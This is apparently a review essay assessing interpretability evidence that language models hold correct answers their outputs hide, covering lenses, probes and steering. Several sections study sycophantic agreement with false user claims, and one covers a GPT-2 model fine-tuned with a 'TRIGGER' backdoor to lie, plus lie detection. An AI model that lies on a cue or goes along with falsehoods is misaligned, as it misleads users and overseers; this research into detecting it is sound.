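Attention in each layer is split among several heads, which each read from earlier positions in their own way. Halawi and colleagues suspected that some heads in late layers attend to earlier examples of the same category as the input and copy their labels. If the input is "beet", such a head would attend to the label "sport" after "tomato" and "garlic", and raise the score of "sport".

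To find these heads, they scored every head in GPT-J on the toy task. A head's score was its attention to the labels of examples in the same category as the new item, minus its average attention to labels of the other categories. They then set the output of the five highest-scoring heads, about 1% of the total, to zero. Across the 14 real datasets, this closed an average of 38.9% of the accuracy gap between prompts with correct examples and prompts with wrong ones, and it lowered accuracy by 1.3 points when the examples were correct. Removing five random heads barely helped. When only half of the labels in the prompt were wrong, removing the five chosen heads closed only 15% of the gap.

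Heads that the researchers picked on one artificial task also mattered on 14 others, which is good causal evidence. Removing all the attention heads after layer 16 raised GPT-J's accuracy to 47.6%, about as much as removing the late layers entirely, whereas removing only the late MLPs left it at 38.0%. In GPT-NeoX, removing the late heads didn't improve accuracy.

### Later work on misleading prompts

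Belrose and colleagues found the same pattern with the tuned lens in other models, including BLOOM-560M, where the logit lens works badly, so the pattern is unlikely to be only a quirk of the logit lens. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025), which studied how models learn a rule from sums whose answers are all off by one, identified two more groups of heads that help process false examples. That fits the finding that removing five heads closed less than half the gap.

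*Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (2025) also found that stopping early helps. It used a threshold to determine the exit layer for each prompt. On prompts with harmful context, this beat the full model on most datasets and for a wide range of thresholds.

Other researchers have studied sycophancy, where a model goes along with a user's wrong opinion. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) compared logit lens readings for the same question with and without such an opinion, and swapped vectors between the two runs to test whether the later layers cause the agreement. According to *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026), the model encodes the user's opinion at the final position before it retrieves an answer, in a form that the logit lens can't read. An apparent late reversal in the lens readings could therefore result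 from something that happened several layers earlier.

### False premises in routine requests

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Correcting*, tested whether each model knew the relevant fact for each item. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 300 requests that each contain a false claim, and checked every request by hand. One asks for the key features of Tesla's Model S "when it first launched in 2008", although the car went on sale in 2012. Each model received the request by itself and inside up to ten versions of a routine task. These versions combined background (the user is writing a thesis), a format (LaTeX, 50 words) and an instruction to stick to the task.

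Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model, corrected 291 of the 300 claims when they stood alone. It accepted 134 of those 291 (46%) in at least one of the task versions. The rates for the other seven models ranged from 19% for Qwen3.5-Plus to 90% for GPT-5.1.

These rates are high partly because a single lapse in ten attempts counted as a failure. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a rate of 31%, but it fully accepted the false claim only 4% of the time in another test, which seems to have used one combined context per claim. Ten independent attempts at 4% each would produce at least one lapse in about 34% of cases. GPT-5.1 fully accepted the false claim 30% of the time in that other test.

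Some of the instructions also come close to asking the model not to correct anything. Chen and colleagues varied how explicit these instructions were in a test on four models. GPT-5.1 fully accepted 10% of the claims when given only a length limit, and 90% when told to state the claim as fact without caveats. A model that obeys such an instruction may still represent the claim as false. The design is therefore useful for separating what a model knows from what it outputs, but the output is weak evidence of a mistaken belief.

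### What the internal analysis located

Chen and colleagues compared the internal states of Qwen3.5-9B on the 134 claims when it corrected them and when it didn't. They located the depth at which the two kinds of run diverge, but did not use a lens to look for the correct fact, such as the year 2012. At the last position of the prompt, the vectors overlapped at layers 3 to 7, separated most clearly at layers 11 to 23 and moved slightly closer again at layers 27 to 31. The researchers conclude that the model settles on accepting the claim in the middle layers.

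But the prompts differ as well as the responses. One set contains only the claim, while the other adds background, format and scope instructions. The vectors would probably separate even if the model corrected the claim in both. Qwen3.5-9B corrected 157 claims in every context it received, so Chen and colleagues could have compared those runs with the 134 failures to see which differences are associated with accepting a falsehood.

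Their evidence that the model still registers the error is also weak. The vectors at the claim's tokens were nearly identical with and without the task (cosine similarity above 0.99). But in the examples they print, most of the format and scope instructions come after the claim, so they couldn't have changed those vectors.

They also used teacher forcing to measure how low a probability the model assigned to the claim's tokens. The values with and without the task correlated at 0.96, which they interpret as the model being equally surprised by the falsehood in both cases. But a claim about an obscure product contains improbable words whether or not it is true. To isolate the effect of the error, they would have to compare "launched in 2008" with "launched in 2012".

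The attention readings have a similar problem. At layers 3 to 11, the last position attended to the claim about 0.6 times as much with the task as without it, and at layers 19 to 27, more than twice as much. The task may divert attention from the falsehood, as Chen and colleagues believe, or the differences may simply come from a longer prompt that ends with formatting instructions.

Their intervention, called steering, is more informative. They averaged the difference between the vectors in the correcting and accepting runs over 30 separate pairs of prompts, then added the result to the model's vector at layer 11 during generation. This raised the correction rate on the 134 claims from 0% to 58.2%, counting replies that only partly challenged the claim. In a test on 20 prompts, the correction rate was 50% with the averaged vector and 10% with a random vector of the same size.

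The vector was the same for every claim, so it can't have supplied the year a particular car went on sale. It seems to have made the model more likely to object, and the model then drew on its own knowledge. This is decent evidence that the knowledge remained available during the task. Simply telling the model to check the facts had part of the same effect, with a correction rate of 20.5%.

The steering also lowered accuracy on a sample of MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, from 77.6% to 61.0%. Chen and colleagues report no test on true claims, so it is unclear how often the steered model would wrongly object to them. A user who doesn't know which claims are false would need that error rate before relying on the corrections.

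### Counting letters

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) tests models on completing sentences that contain nothing misleading, such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is", where the correct answer is 3. The study covers base and instruction-trained versions of Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models with 2 to 9 billion parameters.

The models could hardly do the task. They were tested on 10,000 prompts, divided equally among true counts of 1, 2 and 3. The base models were right about a third of the time, no better than guessing, and the instruction-trained versions about 40% of the time. Qwen and Gemma models nearly always answered 1, while Llama models spread their answers almost evenly.

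Datta and colleagues therefore rely on probes to show that the models have the answer. For each letter, they trained a linear probe to predict the letter's count in a word from a layer's vector, and tested it on words left out of training. At the last token of the word, the probes were more than 80% accurate at most layers. At the end of the prompt, where the model has to answer, probe accuracy in Qwen2.5-3B was consistently below 80%.

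Testing on new words rules out a probe that merely memorised the count for each word, but not one that does the counting itself. If the vector records which letters the word contains, a probe trained on thousands of correct counts could learn to add up the relevant features, even if the model never does so. The result shows only that the vectors contain enough information to work out the count, not that the model has computed it.

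For the late suppression, Datta and colleagues used the logit lens on about 100 wrong answers per model. At each layer, they calculated

Δp = p(the model's answer) − p(the correct answer)

The final layer increased this gap by about 30 percentage points in Qwen2.5-3B and by about 7 in Llama-3.2-3B. The researchers interpret the increase as suppression of the correct count. However, some increase was inevitable. The gap is close to zero in early layers, where no number has much probability, and it had to be positive at the output because the researchers selected wrong answers.

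The gap can also grow while the correct answer becomes more likely. If the probability of the correct count rises from 0.10 to 0.30 and that of the wrong count from 0.15 to 0.55, the gap grows from 0.05 to 0.25. An average gap also can't show whether the correct count was ever more likely than the wrong one.

A simpler explanation may be Qwen's tendency to answer 1. If the last layer raises the score of "1" for every word, it will appear to suppress the correct answer for "distribution" and support it for a word with one "i". An analysis of errors alone would include only the cases where this increase does harm. Swapping activations between prompts provided some additional support, since one late attention head in Qwen2.5-3B consistently pushed the output away from the correct count. But no head stood out as carrying the count from the word to the end of the prompt. The information may arrive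 there too weak or scattered to outweigh a strong preference for 1.

### A model trained to answer falsely on cue

Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, tested the suppression hypothesis directly and got a negative result. Nyoma fine-tuned the two smallest versions of GPT-2 (117 and 345 million parameters) to answer simple factual questions correctly, but to give a specific wrong answer whenever the word "TRIGGER" came before the question. A logit lens on the middle layers showed the true answer in only 5–15% of cases.

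Steering recovered a little more. Nyoma averaged the difference between the model's vectors on honest and triggered runs, then added it during triggered runs on 20 facts that weren't used to calculate it. Over three training runs, the smallest GPT-2 averaged 7.7 correct answers (38%) despite the trigger without steering, and 10.0 with it.

A similar attempt on Qwen2.5-1.5B, which lied because the prompt told it to play a role, failed. Subtracting the direction associated with lying did not restore the truth in any of eight cases, and adding it to eight runs where the model had answered honestly never produced a plausible lie. Adding it at first appeared to work every time because Nyoma had counted any answer without the correct word as a lie, even if it was incoherent.

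Most of *Rift* is about detecting lies rather than recovering the truth. Its main measure is residual rank, the share of a prompt's internal variation that lies outside its eight strongest directions. In the smallest GPT-2, residual rank was 0.165 when a trigger in the prompt made the model lie, and 0.077 for the same wrong answers from a model that Nyoma had trained to give them without a trigger. Nyoma attributes the difference to a conflict with known truth. But the trigger also makes the prompt longer, which allows more variation outside the eight directions. A ten-token prompt can have at most two further directions, and a thirteen-token prompt at most five. Honest answers without the trigger scored 0.076, almost the same as the untriggered wrong answers, as expected if length were responsible. In some later tests on other models, Nyoma controlled for length and a smaller difference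 remained.

### Why the lens found so little

Nyoma attributes the result to the logit lens, arguing that GPT-2's middle layers do not translate cleanly through the output matrix. This is plausible but incomplete, since the lens worked fairly well on GPT-2 in nostalgebraist's original tests. The criterion for recovering an answer may also have been too strict. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how, in a twelve-layer model like the smallest GPT-2, the right token might enter the top 20 at layer 6 and reach first place only at the last layer. If recovery required first place, the lens would miss such an answer in the middle layers even though the model went on to give it.

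*Rift* doesn't state which layers Nyoma read or what counted as recovery. Either the criterion or the questions must have differed from those used for steering, because the lens at the last layer reproduces the output, which was correct 38% of the time on the steering questions.

The model's small size could also be responsible. GPT-2 knows relatively few facts, and Nyoma doesn't report how many of the 20 test questions it answered correctly without the trigger. If it never knew an answer, neither a lens nor steering could recover it. Small size alone doesn't rule out useful middle layers, though, because the effect of false examples appeared in models with 410 and 560 million parameters.

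Alternatively, the hypothesis may be wrong for this kind of falsehood. A model trained on fixed pairs of questions and wrong answers can learn to map "TRIGGER" and "France" directly to the wrong city, without first computing the correct one. False worked examples are different because the model has to learn the wrong labels from the prompt, and its usual associations may form first. In Deng's experiments, one model that learned to reverse its answers kept the old preference in its middle layers and another didn't, so fine-tuning may either preserve that preference or remove it.

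Applying the same lens to honest runs, as a control, would help decide between these explanations by showing how often the lens finds an answer that the model is about to give. If it found the truth in 10% of those runs too, the negative result would be almost no evidence about suppression. If it found the truth in 80%, the result would be strong evidence that the triggered model doesn't compute the truth in a readable form. Without that figure, the result is only weak evidence against the hypothesis, though it shows that a lens may not find the truth even in a model trained on it.

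### How well each study established knowledge

| Study | Evidence that the model knows | Source of the falsehood | Did middle layers favour the correct answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halawi and colleagues | Average accuracy with correct examples | False labels in the prompt | More often than the output did |
| Chen and colleagues | It corrects the same claim when the claim stands alone | A claim in the user's request | Not tested |
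| Datta and colleagues | Probes that trained on the correct counts | The model's own answering habits | Unclear from the average gap |
| Nyoma | Fine-tuning on correct answers | Fine-tuning on wrong answers after a trigger | In 5–15% of cases |

Chen and colleagues have the best evidence that a model knows the correct fact, but they never looked for that fact inside the model. Halawi and colleagues looked for correct answers inside the model, but showed only on average that the model knew them. A study could combine the two approaches by selecting questions that a model reliably answers correctly, adding a misleading prompt, and tracking the correct answer and several matched false ones through the layers. Chen and colleagues' 134 claims would be a good starting point, at least those that concern a date or a name.

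### Errors without a misleading prompt

Copying false labels, the mechanism behind errors from false worked examples, can't explain why Qwen3-8B answers Saskatoon, because the prompt contains no false label. So there is no obvious reason why stopping at an earlier layer would help. On ordinary multiple-choice questions, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal found that answers from the layer where the choice emerges were mostly less accurate than the model's final output.

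The cases that Chen and colleagues studied are even further from misconceptions, since the model corrects the claim when it appears alone. The nine claims that Qwen3.5-9B failed to correct in isolation may include real misconceptions, but the internal analysis excludes them. Letter counting is closer in one respect, because the error comes from the model rather than the user. But a general tendency to answer 1 is different from a false belief about a particular word, and Llama's answers are spread almost evenly, which suggests guessing rather than confidence.

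Nyoma's comparison model may be the closest match to a model that learned a myth from its training text, because it learned wrong answers to factual questions and gives them without any trigger. Nyoma assumes that the model holds no true answers that conflict with the false ones, but GPT-2 had already been trained on a large amount of web text and presumably knew some of the facts before fine-tuning. A researcher could test which facts GPT-2 knows, fine-tune it on false answers to those questions, and then look for the true answers in its middle layers. Nyoma reports only one lens measurement for the comparison model, the number of different tokens that rank first across the upper layers, and this doesn't show whether the true answer was among them.

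## Classifiers trained on internal states

A lens can miss a fact that a layer stores in a form the output matrix can't decode. Probes avoid this limitation because researchers train them to find whatever pattern in a layer's vectors best separates right answers from wrong ones, whether or not the model's output depends on that pattern. The strongest claims that models contain knowledge that their outputs don't reflect come from probes, so those claims depend on what the probes detect.

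### How to train and test a probe

Researchers collect a model's answers to many questions, label each one right or wrong, and save the vector h at a chosen layer and position. The simplest probe then computes

p(right) = σ(w · h + b)

Here w · h multiplies each number in the vector by a weight and adds up the results, b is a constant added to that sum, and σ turns the total into a probability, as in the DPO formula. Training adjusts only w and b, not the language model, to raise this probability for right answers and lower it for wrong ones.

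A probe's score on its own training data means very little. Vectors in Mistral-7B have 4,096 numbers, so a linear probe can usually fit 4,000 examples perfectly, even if the labels are random. Researchers therefore test the probe on questions it was not trained on, and use a separate set of questions to choose which layer to probe.

A probe can be used for flagging or choosing. In flagging, it scores the model's answer, and a low score counts as a warning. In choosing, it scores several candidate answers to the same question, and the one with the highest score becomes the answer. A probe can be good at flagging and useless at choosing. Suppose it gives Paris 0.95 as the capital of France, but gives Saskatoon 0.30 and Regina 0.20 as the capital of Saskatchewan. The low score correctly flags Saskatoon as doubtful, perhaps because the model was trained on little text about Saskatchewan, but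 the probe still ranks Saskatoon above Regina, the correct answer.

The difficulty of the question can't help a probe choose between candidate answers, because it is the same for all of them. Choosing correctly is therefore much better evidence that the model has the fact. But the probe normally reads the vector after the model has processed the candidate, so it tests whether the model can recognise Regina when Regina is in the input. Suppression is different, because it would require Regina to lead at a middle layer before the model answers.

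### Which token to read

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) found in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* that how well a probe works depends on which words of a reply it reads. They let base and instruction-trained versions of Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B answer freely. In a reply such as "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", only "Hartford" determines whether the answer is right. The researchers used another language model to locate these exact answer tokens and trained separate probes at several positions. The table shows the AUROC for the instruction-trained models.

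| Detector | Mistral, TriviaQA | Llama, TriviaQA | Mistral, maths | Llama, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest output score among the answer tokens | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Probe at the end of the reply | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Probe at the answer | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

On TriviaQA, the probe at the answer beat the output score by 0.10 for Mistral but only 0.04 for Llama. The probe at the end of the question reached 0.76 and 0.77 before the model had produced any of its answer, so it must have detected how likely the model was to get the question right. A good part of what probes detect on TriviaQA may therefore concern the question, which doesn't help find the correct answer.

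### Choosing among thirty samples

Orgad and colleagues also drew 30 answers to each TriviaQA question at a temperature of 1 and sorted the questions by the pattern of answers. They trained probes to recognise each pattern from a single answer. Questions to which the model gave more than ten different answers were easy to recognise, with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.90. The group closest to confident misconceptions, questions to which the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time, was much harder to recognise, with an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.67.

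The researchers then used the error-detecting probe to choose one of the 30 answers, which made the model more accurate on all three datasets tested. For Mistral-7B, the gain reached 30 to 40 points on some groups of questions, including those where the model mostly gave one wrong answer but produced the right one at least once. Its accuracy barely changed on TriviaQA questions that it mostly answered correctly.

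The results for individual groups slightly overstate how well the probe works. If researchers select questions whose most common answer is wrong, majority voting always fails on them, so any rule that departs from the majority can look good by comparison. The overall gain doesn't have this problem, and it is evidence that a probe can recover correct answers, but only when they appear among the samples. If a model answers Saskatoon in all 30 samples, the probe can't choose anything else. Orgad and colleagues present the method as a diagnostic tool, not as a way to fix errors.

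### Answers that the model recognises but never produces

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, tested choosing in more detail. They pair every correct answer to a question with every plausible wrong one, and define the model's knowledge of the fact as

K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs

The scores can come from the model's output or from a probe. The model counts as having hidden knowledge if the probe gives a reliably higher K than any score based on the output.

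The example question for Gemma 2 9B is which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. The question has two correct and four wrong candidate answers, which make eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer.

| Candidate | Probability of the answer | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (correct) | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (correct) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
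| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| K | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The probe ranks both correct answers above all the wrong ones, although the model would most likely have answered BMW. But it scores every candidate below 0.5, so a detector with that threshold would reject all six. The margin between Volvo and BMW Group is also tiny.

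The full study used about 1,700 questions on four relations (spouse, manufacturer, record label and author) and instruction-trained versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma 2 9B. For each question, Gekhman and colleagues drew 1,000 answers at a temperature of 1, had another language model grade them, and added the gold answer if it was missing. They trained the probe on pairs of answers to about 2,000 other questions. Each pair had a correct answer that the model gave by default and a wrong one sampled at a high temperature.

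The probe had a higher K than every output-based score for all three models and all four relations. On average, its K was 40% higher than that of the best output-based score (0.70 rather than 0.50, for example). The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. P(True) was always the best output-based score, so asking a model to check an answer reveals some knowledge that its own answers don't.

For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. This is the most striking evidence for hidden knowledge, because a high output probability can't explain the high rank of an answer the model almost never generates.

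The probe's success could have another explanation, though. The added answers came from Wikidata, while the wrong ones were random samples, some presumably garbled or incomplete. Because the probe was trained on default answers and high-temperature errors, it may have learned to favor well-formed names. A control could add a matched false answer from Wikidata, such as the spouse of a similar person, and count how often the probe ranks it first. The main results don't include this control.

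The probe may also have learned which answers are common. A few large record labels are correct for many songs, and a probe trained on record-label questions could favour them regardless of the song. The gap also appeared for questions about spouses, where this can't explain much of the result because the same person is rarely the answer to more than one question. So I don't expect the whole effect to disappear with better controls, but the 40% may well shrink.

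For someone who wants the right answer, accuracy matters more than K. The table shows the average accuracy across the three models.

| How to pick the answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The model's default answer | 21.2% |
| Most common of 1,000 samples | 22.0% |
| Most probable sample | 22.3% |
| Sample that the probe rates highest | 23.7% |
| Same, with the gold answer added if missing | 32.0% |
| Perfect choice among the samples | 44.3% |

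Choosing with the probe gained 2.5 points over the default answer, but taking the most probable sample would have gained 1.1 points anyway. The samples contained a correct answer for 44.3% of the questions, and the probe picked one for about half of these. The jump to 32.0% requires someone to supply the gold answer, so it shows that models can recognise more facts than they produce, but not that a user could recover the extra facts.

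A user could try to get around this by having the probe score candidates from another source, such as a list of every city in Saskatchewan. This could recover the correct answer without anyone having to know it beforehand, but a longer list also includes more false answers that could score highest.

### What labelled examples add

Unlike the output-based scores, the probe in this comparison was trained on thousands of labelled answers. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) examined where a probe's advantage comes from. They used two older base models, GPT2-XL (2019) and GPT-J (2021), and three datasets with two possible answers per question: BoolQ (yes-or-no search queries), SciQ (science questions) and CREAK (true and false claims). With only two options, flagging one as wrong is the same as choosing the other.

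The probes were more accurate than the outputs on all three datasets. For GPT-J, the outputs and probes scored 61.8% and 62.5% on BoolQ, 84.1% and 88.6% on SciQ, and 50.4% and 71.0% on CREAK. But Liu and colleagues rarely found the output confident in a wrong answer while the probe was confident in the right one. This was common only on CREAK, where the outputs did no better than guessing and a better prompt might have changed the result.

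More often, either the output or the probe gave a probability near 0.5. Suppose the output gives a false claim a 0.80 probability of being true and the probe gives it 0.45. The probe counts as correct because 0.45 is below 0.5, but that figure indicates little more than uncertainty. Liu and colleagues attribute much of the probes' advantage to such cases, because the probes were better calibrated, meaning that answers they rated at 70% were right about 70% of the time.

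Calibration can't fully explain the probes' higher accuracy, because moving every probability closer to 0.5 wouldn't change which answer is more likely. To improve accuracy, a probe has to move some probabilities across 0.5, which it might do by removing a general preference for "true". The outputs were also right on some questions where the probes were unsure. A weighted average of the two reached 90.5% accuracy on SciQ with GPT-J, better than either alone.

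The labelled examples may account for much of the gain. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct answers, its output beat the probe by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, but lost by 1.7 on BoolQ. Fine-tuning may draw out knowledge the model already had, so this result doesn't refute hidden knowledge. But it is weak evidence for hidden knowledge when a trained probe beats the output of a model that wasn't fine-tuned. The comparison by Gekhman and colleagues has the same weakness, although ranking many candidate answers is a harder test than choosing between two.

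### Errors that resemble correct recall

Another objection is that probes detect whether a model is using something it learned about the subject, not whether its answer is true. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with Barack Obama. A model that has learned to associate him with Chicago can use that association to answer correctly that he studied there, or wrongly that he was born there. For an obscure person, the model has no such association and may name a plausible city.

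To separate the two kinds of error, they gave base versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral-7B 12,293 prompts about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth. They then blocked attention to the person's name and measured how far the next-token probabilities shifted. The measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the original probabilities P and the new ones Q:

JS = ½ Σ P ln(P/M) + ½ Σ Q ln(Q/M), where M = ½(P + Q)

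The shift, measured in nats, is 0 if nothing changes and 0.69 if P and Q have no tokens in common. An error counted as associated if its shift was larger than the average for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers and made 1,406 associated and 7,381 unassociated errors.

Cheang and colleagues trained separate detectors for each kind of error, using 1,000 errors and 1,000 correct answers, and tested them on 200 of each. The last row of the table comes from a smaller test without training.

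| Detector | Llama, associated | Llama, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe at the prompt's last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Agreement among five samples | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.84 |

Every method works well on unassociated errors and poorly on associated ones. Models are about as confident in associated errors as in correct answers, so the probability of the answer is useless for detecting them. Saskatoon is probably an associated error, since the word "Saskatchewan" presumably triggers it.

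The way the errors were divided exaggerates the contrast somewhat. The dividing line is an average over correct answers, so many correct answers must fall below it, while every associated error lies above it. Unassociated errors depend less on the name by definition, which makes them easier to tell apart from correct answers. But if the vectors contained a strong signal of truth, a probe should still have detected it among the associated errors, and it detected only a weak one. The best probe scored 0.69 and 0.63, better than the answer's probability but, for Mistral, hardly better than resampling.

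These results can coexist with the much higher scores from Orgad and colleagues. For any one detector, the AUROC on a mixture of errors is the average of its AUROCs on each kind, weighted by how common each kind is. Associated errors made up 16% of Llama's errors. With AUROCs of 0.69 and 0.93, the combined figure would be

0.16 × 0.69 + 0.84 × 0.93 ≈ 0.89

A detector with this seemingly good score still misses many of the errors that users are most likely to believe. Associated errors are also more common on well-known subjects. Among answers about the people with the most Wikipedia views, 14% were associated errors and 34% were unassociated errors, so about 29% of the errors were associated.

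### Probes on confident errors alone

Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested probes on answers that stayed the same under resampling, so that disagreement between samples could not reveal errors. The questions came from FinQA and TAT-QA, two datasets of numerical questions about companies' financial filings. When all eight resamples agreed on a FinQA answer, it was wrong 15% to 23% of the time. On these unanimous answers, linear probes had an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.77 across Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, while the best output-based measures reached 0.55 to 0.63.

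This result is the clearest evidence that a model's internal states can indicate a confident error that its output hardly shows. The finding may not extend to misconceptions, because a model that repeatedly gives the wrong figure for a company's growth has probably read the wrong row or miscalculated.

An AUROC of 0.77 is useful for deciding which answers a person should check, but not for much more. If 200 of 1,000 unanimous answers are wrong, and the probe's scores follow bell curves of equal width for right and wrong answers, a probe that catches 160 of the errors would also flag about 336 correct answers. Checking the same total of 496 answers at random would catch about 99 errors.

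The main evidence on confident factual errors comes from probes that Huang and colleagues trained on Mistral-7B. The probes' AUROC rose with depth, from 0.74 at layer 8 to 0.75 at layer 16, 0.78 at layer 24 and 0.81 at layer 31 of 32. Output entropy had an AUROC of 0.69 on a different sample of Mistral's confident answers. Ten passes of standard preference training made the model more overconfident but barely changed the probes' scores (0.74, 0.77, 0.79 and 0.80).

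The AUROC rises with depth, which doesn't fit the idea that late layers overwrite the middle layers' information about whether an answer is true. If they did, the AUROC should peak in the middle and fall towards the end. Instead, the probe works best at layer 31, where the leading token has usually stopped changing. But this result covers only the signal that an answer is wrong, and the late layers could still displace the correct answer, Regina.

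The 0.81 is probably too optimistic, because the probe could gain from recognising which dataset a question came from. According to the breakdown by dataset, 72% of the post-trained Mistral's confident errors were on PopQA, compared with 50% of its confident correct answers. If the samples had these proportions, a detector that only told PopQA from TriviaQA would have an AUROC of

½ + ½ × (0.72 − 0.50) = 0.61

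PopQA's questions follow fixed templates, so a classifier should easily tell them from TriviaQA's. Cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on four-fifths of the examples and tests on the rest, doesn't control for this difference, because both datasets appear in the training and test examples. A fairer test would train on one dataset and test on the other, or match each error with a correct answer to the same type of question about an equally famous subject.

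The sample size is also hard to explain, because Huang and colleagues describe 2,000 confident errors, but the model at the start of the preference training made only 1,615 on all 22,267 questions. Some of the errors must have come from another model or other questions. If they came from another model, some labels may be wrong for the model under test.

All of these tests on confident errors measure whether a probe can flag a wrong answer. To test whether a probe can pick out the right one, researchers could take the 500 recurring confident errors from Mistral-7B, feed the model each question with the gold answer and several matched false answers, and see which answer the probe scores highest. If it consistently scored Regina above both Saskatoon and Moose Jaw as the capital of Saskatchewan, that would be strong evidence that the model's internal states distinguish the correct answer even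 when the model confidently gives a wrong one.

### From one kind of question to another

A probe would be much more useful if it worked on errors unlike those in its training data. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on the other nine. The datasets covered tasks such as factual recall, common sense, mathematics and the sentiment of film reviews. Most scores were above 0.5, which might suggest a general signal of truth.

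But they counted reversed results as successes, so an AUROC of 0.40 became 0.60 and no score could fall below 0.5. When they subtracted the AUROC of the best output-based measure, little advantage remained. The exceptions were mostly pairs of similar tasks, such as two sets of factual questions. They also found some transfer from TriviaQA to mathematics but not in the other direction, which they could not explain. They conclude that models have several task-specific signals of correctness instead of a universal one.

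Transfer can fail even within factual recall. Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to refuse questions on which it made unassociated errors and to keep its correct answers. The model then refused 82% of new questions that had led to unassociated errors, but only 28% of those that had led to associated errors. It also refused 29.5% of the questions it had answered correctly. When they trained it on associated errors instead, it refused 33% of new questions that had led to such errors. The experiment used fine-tuning rather than a probe, but it suggests that a detector trained on guesses about obscure people would do little to catch errors caused by a strong false association.

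Popular myths may be even harder for a probe to detect. They concern familiar topics, and the model has usually seen the false answer many times, so internally they may look like correct recall. The ten datasets that Orgad and colleagues used include no collection of myths, and none of deliberate lies, where a model could give the right answer but follows an instruction not to. Training a probe on TruthfulQA wouldn't show whether it can detect myths, because the dataset's true answers so often contain "no" that the probe could learn to detect the word instead of the truth.

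## Interventions meant to bring the correct answer out

Probes show that a model's vectors sometimes contain information identifying a correct answer the model doesn't give, but not whether its output depends on that information. To find out, researchers change a vector partway through the model, let the remaining layers run as usual and see whether the answer changes. Suppose Qwen3-8B wrongly names Saskatoon as the capital of Saskatchewan, but answers Regina when researchers weaken the part of the layer 16 vector that represents Saskatoon. This would show that the later layers can produce the correct answer from what is left in the vector, which reading layer 16 alone could not establish.

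The main risk is that the intervention itself supplies the answer. Adding Regina's row of the output matrix to the last vector would make almost any model answer Regina, even one that had never learned the capital. A convincing intervention therefore contains nothing specific to the correct answer and works better than an equally strong change of another kind. Removing the heads that copy false labels meets this standard, as does the general steering vector that made Qwen3.5-9B object to false claims. Nyoma's steering of a model trained to lie recovered little. In all of these cases, and in the study that combines readings and interventions most closely, the error came from a misleading prompt or a trigger.

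### Five ways to plant a falsehood

Davide and Collovà applied a lens, a probe and an intervention to the same errors. They used Minerva-7B-Instruct, a 32-layer model from 2024 by Sapienza University in Rome, trained on equal amounts of Italian and English text. For each of 25 well-known facts, they wrote five Italian prompts containing the same falsehood. Four of the prompts present the falsehood openly (as a false premise, a leading question, a common opinion or a claim from an invented source) and then ask for the truth. The fifth presupposes the falsehood and often asks about something else, as in "How many inhabitants does London, capital of France, have?"

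Minerva got 29 of the 125 prompts wrong. Of these errors, 18 came from prompts that presupposed a falsehood, and one to four came from each of the other framings. Minerva gave the correct answer for every fact under at least one framing, so missing information does not explain its errors.

However, most of the framings ask for the fact itself, whereas the London prompt asks for a population. A reply that gives London's correct population would apparently count as an error because it doesn't name Paris. Some of these errors are therefore failures to correct the user rather than misconceptions about the capital of France. Davide and Collovà also don't report how probable the wrong answers were, so it is unclear whether any of them were confident errors.

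### Looking for the truth in 29 errors

For each error, Davide and Collovà used the Jacobian lens and, separately, the logit lens to check whether the correct name was among the top ten tokens at any of layers 19 to 29. They also trained a probe on 640 prompts about 64 other facts to tell true premises from false ones.

| Reading | Errors in which it found the truth | False alarms on 20 true premises |
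|---|---|---|
| Jacobian lens, layers 19–29 | 25 of 29 | Not reported |
| Logit lens, same layers | 21 of 29 | Not reported |
| Probe, layer 28 | 14 of 29 | 5 |
| Probe, layer 10 (its best layer) | 18 of 29 | 4 |

The Jacobian lens tracks a name that the researchers have already chosen, such as Paris, while the probe only estimates whether the premise is false. The two are therefore not directly comparable, even though the lens looks much better.

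The missing false-alarm rates matter more. Davide and Collovà leave them out because a lens produces a rank rather than a decision, but the top-ten cutoff turns that rank into one. They could have applied the same cutoff to a matched false answer, such as Madrid in the question about France. The correct name ranked first at some layer in only 5 of the 29 errors. In their own example, a question about the Mona Lisa, the Jacobian lens showed several competing painters at 16% of the model's depth, which suggests that rival answers often appear too. So the figure of 25 may partly measure how well the lens picks up the topic.

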